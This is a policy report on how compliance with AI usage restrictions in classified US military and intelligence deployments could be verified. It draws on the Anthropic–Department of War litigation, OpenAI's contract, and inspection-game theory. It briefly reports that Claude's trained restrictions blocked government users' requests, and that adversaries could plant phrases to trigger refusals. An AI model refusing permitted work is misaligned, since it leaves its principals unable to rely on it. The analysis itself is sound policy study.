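# Verifying usage restrictions on AI in classified deployments without public disclosure

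## Usage restrictions, classified networks and the problem of checking

Verifying a usage restriction on AI in a classified deployment means establishing, for people who are not allowed to look, that a government keeps to a stated limit on how it uses an AI system. For example, the agency that runs a classified network and the company that supplied its language model can both claim that nobody uses the model on that network for mass surveillance of the country's own people. Journalists, voters, most members of Congress and nearly all of the company's own staff cannot read the prompts to check. The evidence has to reach them through someone or something with access, such as an inspector general, a congressional committee, a secret court, or a device that records what the model does. Any such person, body or device is a checker, and the people who need convincing are the audience.

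The question became public in the United States in early 2026. On 9 January Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department took coercive action in February and March against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The number of uses that need checking is also growing. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as promising to have leading models "very soon" on every network in the department, including classified ones.

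### Who can see into a classified network

Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see material up to one of these levels. To see specific material, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that whoever holds the information agrees that the person requires it for an official task. The most sensitive intelligence is kept in compartments with their own access lists. A company engineer with a Top Secret clearance may therefore be allowed to service a server but not to read what analysts type into it.

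The Department of Defense uses separate networks for different classification levels. SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. A commercial model can reach such a network by two routes. In a classified cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs data centres for the government with cleared employees, and the agency rents capacity. The cloud company may hold records of which account called the model, when, and for how long, even where it isn't allowed to see the prompts. In an air-gapped installation, the agency runs its own copy on machines with no connection to outside systems, and the supplier can neither observe nor change what runs there after handing over the model. Because classified clouds are also separate from the public internet, a checker learns more from knowing who operates the machines and whether any signal gets back to the supplier.

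Each party to a classified deployment knows something different. The model company knows how the model behaves but usually not what users ask it to do. Often a contractor, called an integrator, builds the software analysts use to reach the model and knows their workflow. The agency knows why the model is being used. Overseers have legal authority to ask questions, but they depend heavily on the agency to learn that there is something to ask about.

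The supplier's position has weakened further since June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds the condition "without prior approval". Under that wording, a supplier can still monitor use if the agency allows it, but can't switch the model off without approval when it discovers a breach. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which gives a supplier some reason not to press too hard for proof.

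### Contract, policy and law

A restriction can come from a contract, an agency policy or a statute, and its source determines who can change it and who can complain about a breach.

A contractual limit binds the government to the supplier, which can go to court or walk away if the limit is broken. A citizen under surveillance is not a party to the contract and can do neither, and the two sides can amend the text without telling anyone. An "all lawful uses" clause adds no limit of its own, so any restriction has to come from policy and law. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a floor, and holds that a company's red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them. It gives the example of an agency that feeds a model several datasets about Americans, each obtained legally and some bought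 from commercial brokers. From the combination, the model can infer who associates with whom and what they may intend. The agency could then truthfully say that it uses the model only lawfully while doing what is ordinarily called mass surveillance.

The executive branch can change its own policies, such as the White House memorandum, without asking Congress. The memorandum bars the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which does not cover surveillance that an agency has authorised and its lawyers have found lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticises the document for giving agencies little guidance on how to protect civil liberties. As far as the text shows, the administration relies on the chain of command for this, with commanders and agency heads remaining accountable for meeting those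 obligations. Outsiders therefore know who is responsible but get no evidence of what that person did.

Statutes are harder to undo, since only Congress can repeal them, but on military and intelligence AI Congress has so far tended to require information rather than forbid uses. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, section 1061 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the autonomous weapons directive, giving the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration. Section 6602, as Lawfare describes it, requires each part of the intelligence community to track the efficacy, safety, fairness and transparency of its AI.

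### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The best-known American limit on military AI is a Department of Defense policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited by its number, 3000.09. It mainly concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must design the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a human to approve each strike. Most autonomous weapons need approval from the department's own senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, together with the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary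 for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous ones and operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship by shooting at incoming objects. The department can also waive it for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The more important gap for language models is that the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. A model that ranks possible targets, or drafts a strike plan for an officer to sign, probably falls outside it. The House Armed Services Committee appears to agree, because its version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

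The directive is public, but compliance with it is harder to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons when reporters asked, over several months, whether any autonomous system had received approval. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still sharing little information.

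The January 2023 version of the directive is most likely still in force in late 2026. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that fell on about 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending on 24 July, and no new version had appeared in public by early December. An order to revise a directive does not cancel it, so the old text should stand until the department replaces it. The department could, however, have issued a revision without publishing it. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reported on 26 October that Congress was still considering safeguards, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to write them into the 2027 bill.

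### The October 2024 framework

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* applied more directly to the everyday work of a language model. It covered AI used as a component of any national security system, a category that includes classified networks, and left weapons to Directive 3000.09.

The framework's list of prohibited uses barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The list did not include mass domestic surveillance. An agency that profiled a whole city's population to look for terrorists would not have been tracking anyone solely for speaking or worshipping, so full compliance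 with the framework would not have made the claim about surveillance true. Intent or purpose would also have been hard to check, because a record of prompts shows what an analyst asked but only sometimes why.

High-impact uses were allowed with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to rights, safety or national security. The drafters presumed that this included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, and labelling a person a suspected terrorist where the label could affect their liberty. Before such a use, an agency had to write a risk and impact assessment and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to arrange human oversight with clear accountability and give staff a channel for reporting prohibited uses. Where practicable, a reviewing authority with no direct part in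 developing the system was to evaluate it, but the agency's own chief AI officer could fill that role.

Agencies also had to catalogue their high-impact uses. Such an inventory helps inspectors a good deal, because they would otherwise have to discover that a use exists before examining it. But each agency decided for itself which uses met the definition, so it left out any it considered ordinary. Department heads could add categories to the prohibited and high-impact lists and had to publish the additions, with classified annexes where necessary. A footnote ruled out any right that a person could enforce against the government.

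The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House memorandum "rescinds and replaces" 2024's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework's opening pages present it as fulfilling a section of the 2024 memorandum, so it appears to be part of that guidance. To replace it, Trump ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. Some of the rules that now apply may therefore be secret.

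### Coverage, integrity, interpretation and reporting

An inspection at an agency to test the claim about surveillance can go wrong in four ways, even if the inspector has every necessary clearance. These four failures are the basis for judging every mechanism in the sections that follow.

Coverage is the share of all uses of the model that the checker can see. For example, an agency's analysts might type questions into a chat window that keeps a log, while a separate program sends the model millions of phone records overnight and keeps no log. An inspector could read the whole chat log and find nothing wrong, but would see none of the overnight use.

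Integrity concerns whether the record is unaltered. Here both routes keep logs, but the unit being inspected prepares the inspector's copy, and someone there deletes the entries for one week in March.

The problem of interpretation is who decides what a restriction's words mean, and whether that reading is secret. Suppose the inspector has a complete and accurate record showing that the model built profiles of 200,000 residents from location data the agency bought. The agency's lawyers have concluded, in a classified opinion, that analysing purchased data is not "surveillance", so the inspector applies their definition and reports no violation. Weapons policy also relies on unclear terms. According to Arms Control Today, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, which a Senate bill would supply, and according to Just Security, "autonomous weapons" has no settled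 meaning.

Reporting covers what the checker may tell the audience and whether the agency can block that disclosure. Suppose the inspector finds the profiles, rejects the lawyers' interpretation of the restriction, and reports that the agency broke it. If the agency then classifies the report as Top Secret, the public learns only that an inspection took place.

A mechanism can do very well on one of these and fail completely on another. Tamper-proof logs don't help when the definition of a restricted use is secret, and an inspector with full authority to publish may have seen only a tenth of the uses.

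### What different audiences need

If a model company wants grounds to end a contract, a single well-documented breach is enough, provided that someone is allowed to describe it to the company in terms its lawyers can use. This condition can be hard to meet, because a cleared employee who learns of the breach may have no right to tell an uncleared chief executive.

When Congress is looking for grounds to legislate, how a rule works across a department usually matters more than a single incident. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department would do to limit the risks if the new weapons directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. An answer could inform a bill without disclosing any operation.

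The public wants grounds for trust but will see little of the underlying evidence under any arrangement, so it has to judge the checker by its independence, its access and whether it has ever announced bad news. An ally that shares intelligence about its own citizens may want to know what an American model does with that intelligence, and may give little weight to an American official's word.

### The case for secrecy

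The agencies have good reasons for keeping outsiders away, at least from the contents of the record. A prompt can contain the name of a source, or a photograph that only one satellite could have taken. Even a harmless-looking question reveals what the analyst did not know, and an adversary could learn from a list of such questions where its own concealment is working.

Usage figures alone can also reveal sensitive information. If use of a model at one regional command tripled in a week, or if queries in a particular language rose sharply, a foreign intelligence service could take it as warning of an operation. In 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' combined exercise routes, without names. Observers soon found the outlines of military bases in it, because soldiers had been jogging around the perimeters. A supplier that published monthly totals of classified use to reassure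 the public would run a similar risk.

Refusals are the least obvious case. An adversary who knew which requests a model declines could plant matching phrases in its own documents so that the model refuses to process them. If the model has a public version, the adversary could test the phrases on it first. The Federation of American Scientists warns more generally that adversaries can probe systems that take in untrusted material, and that classified settings may reduce this danger without removing it. Publishing exactly how a restriction works inside the software would make the probing easier.

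The arguments for secrecy are much weaker when applied to the rules themselves. The Department of Defense cleared Directive 3000.09 for public release, and the directive does not reveal where any weapon is or what it can see. The arguments also do not show that nobody should check compliance, although an agency can fairly ask that checkers be few, because each additional person with access might leak or be recruited. Classification can hide a breach of the rules as well as an intelligence source. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, but the official who classifies the information usually works for the agency that would have committed the violation.

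## What contracts and court records say about the deployments of 2024 to 2026

Classification hides what users ask a model, but some of the terms on which companies supplied the models are public. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits put sworn declarations and negotiating emails into open court files, and OpenAI posted excerpts from its contract. For Google's and xAI's agreements, outsiders have only press accounts. A sworn statement that the other side had good reason to contest but didn't is better evidence than a company's web page, and a published clause is better evidence than a reporter's paraphrase.

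### Claude Gov's monitor

The fullest public description of a model supplied for national security work is probably in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, on facts that neither side genuinely disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a much weaker form of the real-time safeguard.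 A monitor records a risk score for prompts but can't block them or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Presumably the agency or the company that runs the platform can, in which case an inspector could ask for the scores too, although they are only automated estimates of risk.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model. The company's Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting, allowed it to support classified projects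 but did not entitle it to see the prompts.

Anthropic's lack of access became the central fact of the case. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a declaration that once the company hands over a model, it can't access, alter or shut it down, or view the department's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change until Anthropic trains a complete replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The government's lawyers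 eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

The sabotage argument failed because Anthropic had no connection through which to interfere. Without one, it also could not tell whether the department was obeying the two restrictions, so its coverage was zero. The evidence for this is unusually good, even though it comes from an Anthropic employee's declaration, because the government would have gained by showing that Anthropic did have access and relied on the same declaration for its own account of the testing. However, Lin did not inspect a network herself.

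Anthropic heard about at least one sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the company put into the record. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive who raised the matter was asking about Claude's abilities, law or morality, or something else. Since Anthropic could see neither prompts nor scores, it must have learned of the use some other way, perhaps from the contractor or the press. Asking Palantir seems to have been the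 closest Anthropic came to checking compliance, and Michael cited it as a reason to distrust the company.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare.

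In emails to Michael, Amodei gave practical reasons for each restriction. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

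Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation, which he made formal on 3 March. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the products. The supply chain risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic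 loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

### The objection to supplier vetoes

The government mainly complained that a private company wanted a say in military decisions. Michael wrote that by insisting on limits stricter than the law, Anthropic was seeking "to grant itself an operational veto". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

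Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, made a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection is serious because an officer planning a mission has to know beforehand whether the software will do what the mission requires, and voters can't remove a chief executive whose judgement turns out to be bad.

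It is less clear how much of a veto Anthropic wanted. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, Anthropic could have vetoed any exception to that restriction. The company would also have learned from the calls about every exception the department requested, but not about uses for which the department never called.

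A supplier can observe a deployment without having a veto over it. Claude Gov's monitor already could not intervene. If its scores had gone to a cleared person at Anthropic, the company would have known more but still could not have stopped anything. The argument for secrecy would apply to such an arrangement, but the objection to supplier vetoes mostly would not.

### Two rulings on the supply-chain label

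Hegseth based his determination on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person", and its list of harmful acts ends with the broader words "otherwise manipulate". Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

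Judge Lin, who heard the challenge under section 3252, ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Her evidence included an email from Michael on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the department could still buy its AI from someone else.

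The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

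Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined, rests more on Claude's training than on the usage policy. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin gave little weight to one such incident because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

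The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department will need new versions. They also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

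Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, which did not describe a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

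The two rulings are compatible. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. Anthropic therefore remained under only one of the two designations. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that on 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not ruled on the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

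While it stands, the decision could discourage suppliers from checking compliance as well as from enforcing restrictions. The 2018 act also covers a person who may "extract data" from a product to "surveil" its use. The case did not concern that part of the definition, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. But if motive is irrelevant, a supplier that arranged to receive reports on how the department used its model might fall within the wording. A secretary who had agreed to the reports would have little reason to object, so the supplier's access would depend on his continuing consent.

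The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. Verifying a usage restriction requires roughly this kind of inquiry, and the court allowed Hegseth to treat it as too slow, costly and uncertain.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified deployment on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract excerpts on the same page are narrower than the red lines.

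The contract begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It says the system will not independently direct weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, this clause may exclude very little. The original text on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint.

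After two days the parties added stronger language. The contract now bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". A promise only to obey the law might not cover such purchased data.

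The word "intentionally" leaves a gap in the prohibition. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts using material that includes thousands of messages to and from Americans, the model may produce detailed profiles of some of those Americans even though nobody set out to monitor them. Anthropic raised a similar concern when it warned that Claude might collect more than its user intended. The prohibition also opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing that those laws allow.

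OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the published contract language. If it is binding, it may be the easiest of these limits to check, since a list of account holders would show whether the NSA is on it. It would be harder to learn whether a permitted user was deliberately monitoring Americans, because a checker would have to examine what the user did and why.

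### OpenAI's claim to "independently verify"

OpenAI wrote that its deployment architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It gave three reasons: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates its own safety stack there, including classifiers, and cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop". If this description is accurate, OpenAI has considerably more means of verifying use than Anthropic had. OpenAI made the same comparison, writing that other laboratories had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's order supports this comparison with respect to how much the supplier can see of its model's use.

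Amodei took the opposite view. In an internal memorandum that The Information published and the government put into the court record, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the customer, and Lin's summary of the memorandum gives none of his technical reasons. But the claim he disputed has weaknesses that don't depend on his word.

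The published contract language gives OpenAI no right to operate classifiers, keep logs, station staff or receive reports. Those arrangements appear only in the company's own description. They may be in unpublished parts of the contract, but an outsider can't tell whether the department could withdraw them.

The contract's restrictions also depend on some facts that the safety stack can't observe. From text alone, a classifier may detect a request to compile a dossier on a named American, but it usually can't determine whether the monitoring is deliberate or whether the agency bought the underlying data. Cleared employees could supply some of this context if the department lets them see it. OpenAI did not say how many cleared employees there would be, what they could read, or whom they could tell.

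OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement does not allow. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but weaker for a system that stays connected, or for a model in a data centre that picks targets for other software to strike. The company replies that it does not depend on any single safeguard, since the contract, the law, the safety stack and its staff also apply.

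OpenAI said its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", in answer to the objection that the government could change the rules. The contract excerpts only partly support this. They cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions law and policy without a date, and lawyers would often take "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of use.

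OpenAI said it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, "as with any contract". That would withdraw the model but would not tell the public what had happened. Ending the contract has also since become riskier. The White House memorandum of June is meant to keep suppliers from switching off military systems, and Anthropic's defeat in September showed what a supplier in open dispute with the department can face.

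### Google, xAI and the unpublished agreements

Less is known about the other companies. According to press reports in April 2026, Google's agreement with the department provides for changes to the model's safety filters at the government's request and gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether Google must agree to every change or whether it keeps a record of the changes.

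If the reports are right, Google's filters are weak evidence of compliance. A filter might flag nothing for a month because nobody attempted a restricted use, or because the government had asked for a looser setting. OpenAI, by contrast, says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack. The absence of a veto matters less for verification, because a company could still receive reports of uses it has no power to stop.

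According to press reports in February, xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, again without a published contract. Hegseth's remark to Amodei about vendors who had never raised such concerns suggests that other suppliers accepted the standard without much argument.

| Company and type of evidence | Restriction | Hosting | What the supplier can see | Who else may check | Remedy for breach |
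|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Gov before the designation (court order) | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Partners' platforms | Neither prompts nor risk scores | The department and cloud companies test each model before use; no outside check on use described | Contractual only; no technical means of enforcement |
| OpenAI (contract excerpts and company statements) | All lawful purposes, but no intentional domestic surveillance, and no independent direction of weapons where the rules require human control | Cloud only | By its own account, enough to verify its red lines | Nobody named in the excerpts | Termination |
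| Google (press reports) | No veto over lawful decisions; full terms unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| xAI (press reports) | All lawful uses | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

None of the terms in the table names an independent checker. Inspectors general and congressional committees have powers that don't depend on a contract, but a contract could have helped them by requiring the department to keep logs for a fixed period or to tell someone when a classifier flags a prompt. The published excerpts contain neither requirement. OpenAI mentions a planned working group of AI laboratories, cloud companies and officials, which it describes as a forum for dialogue.

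### What happened on the networks

These documents cover permissions and technical access, and contain almost nothing about what people did with the models. Lin established that Anthropic could see none of this, so her order can't show whether the department kept to the restrictions. OpenAI published its page at the start of its agreement, and the page describes what its safeguards would do but reports no findings from them.

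The little available evidence of use is indirect. The headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* also reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions, but readers have no record against which to check that official description. Judge Lin also cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in about April 2026, weeks after its parent department had labelled the company a risk. Her account of those reports does not include the terms of use. Any evidence that an agency used a model to monitor Americans, or to choose a target that no officer reviewed, would be in the prompts, logs and risk scores, which the agencies and their contractors hold.

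## What a clean inspection report can prove

Suppose a checker gets access to an agency's prompts and logs, reads some of them and reports no violations. The value of that report depends on how likely the checker was to find a violation if there was one. Arms control researchers have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious game-theoretic work on inspection (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). Their results apply fairly well to classified AI.

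### A million sessions

Suppose an agency's analysts hold 1,000,000 sessions with a language model in one month, and 50 of them break a restriction on domestic surveillance. An inspector draws 10,000 sessions at random, 1% of the total, and reads every one. Each violation has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the inspector has to read about 58,000 sessions. At five minutes per session, checking one month of use would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

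These figures assume that the log is complete. If half the violations are missing from it because they run through a program that keeps no record, only 25 are left to find. The sample of 10,000 then has a 22% chance of catching at least one, and the chance for the sample of 58,000 drops from 95% to 78%. The result is the same if the log is complete but the inspector recognises only half of the violations on reading them, which could easily happen when a prompt doesn't reveal why the analyst wrote it. If every violation bypasses the log, the inspector could read all million sessions and find nothing. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study of how to sample items from an assembly line or seismic events under a test ban, Dresher (1962) warned that the inspected party may tamper with the whole population from which the inspector draws the sample.

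An inspector who knows where to look can do much better. Suppose 50,000 of the sessions draw on databases about Americans, and the inspector samples all 10,000 from that group. Even if only 10 of the 50 violations are in that group, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations will also concentrate there. But the inspector needs a reliable way to identify those sessions, and the agency usually supplies the labels.

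### Proving that something did not happen

One session is enough to prove a violation. If an inspector finds that an analyst requested a dossier on a named American journalist with no lawful purpose, the inspector doesn't need to know anything about the other sessions. The inspector could perhaps show that record to a judge or a committee with the journalist's name blacked out.

A clean sample makes large numbers of violations unlikely, but it can't prove that there were none. If an inspector finds nothing in 10,000 sessions drawn at random from a log of one million, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the log holds fewer than about 300 violations. If the log held just one violation, the inspector would have to read 950,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding it. A ban on every instance of a use is therefore much harder to verify than a ban on a programme of such use, yet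 most of the companies' published red lines are worded as absolute bans.

To demonstrate compliance directly, an agency would have to show the whole record, which it has the best reasons to withhold. Readers have to rely on a description of the inspection instead. "We found no violations" is less useful than a statement that also specifies which systems the log covered, what share of sessions the inspector read, who drew the sample and how the inspector defined a violation. Most of these details reveal nothing about sources or targets. But publishing both the sample size and the share of sessions read would let anyone work out how heavily the agency uses the model.

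### Inspection games

Ordinary sampling theory treats violations as defects scattered by chance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends it to an inspected party who plans around the inspector. In an inspection game, the inspector has limited resources, the inspected party has something to gain from breaking the rules, and each chooses a strategy based on what the other is likely to do.

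In Dresher's best-known game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side, which can count the visits, may violate the rules once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. With three months, one inspection and a penalty for getting caught that equals the reward for getting away with it, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of one quarter. If there is no visit that month, the probability for the second month is one third, and if the inspection is still unused, it takes place in the third.

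With one inspection in twelve months, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of only one in thirteen. The probabilities start low because an early visit uses up the only inspection and leaves the agency free to violate the restrictions afterwards. Even under this schedule, which is the inspector's best, an agency that violates in the first month escapes three times out of four.

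In this game the inspector learns nothing about months without a visit. With stored logs, an inspector who arrives in March could still read January's sessions. For language models, a rule that the agency must keep complete logs for several years may therefore be more useful than frequent visits. This advantage disappears if the agency can edit or delete the logs before the inspector arrives.

The inspector can also do better by committing to a policy and announcing it in advance. Von Stengel discusses Michael Maschler's 1966 version, in which the inspector commits to a randomised schedule and the other side knows the probabilities but not the dates. The inspected party then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A checker could announce that it will read 6% of sessions, provided the agency can't predict which ones. The commitment has to be credible, however, and an agency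 that controls the inspector's access can undermine it by delaying a visit.

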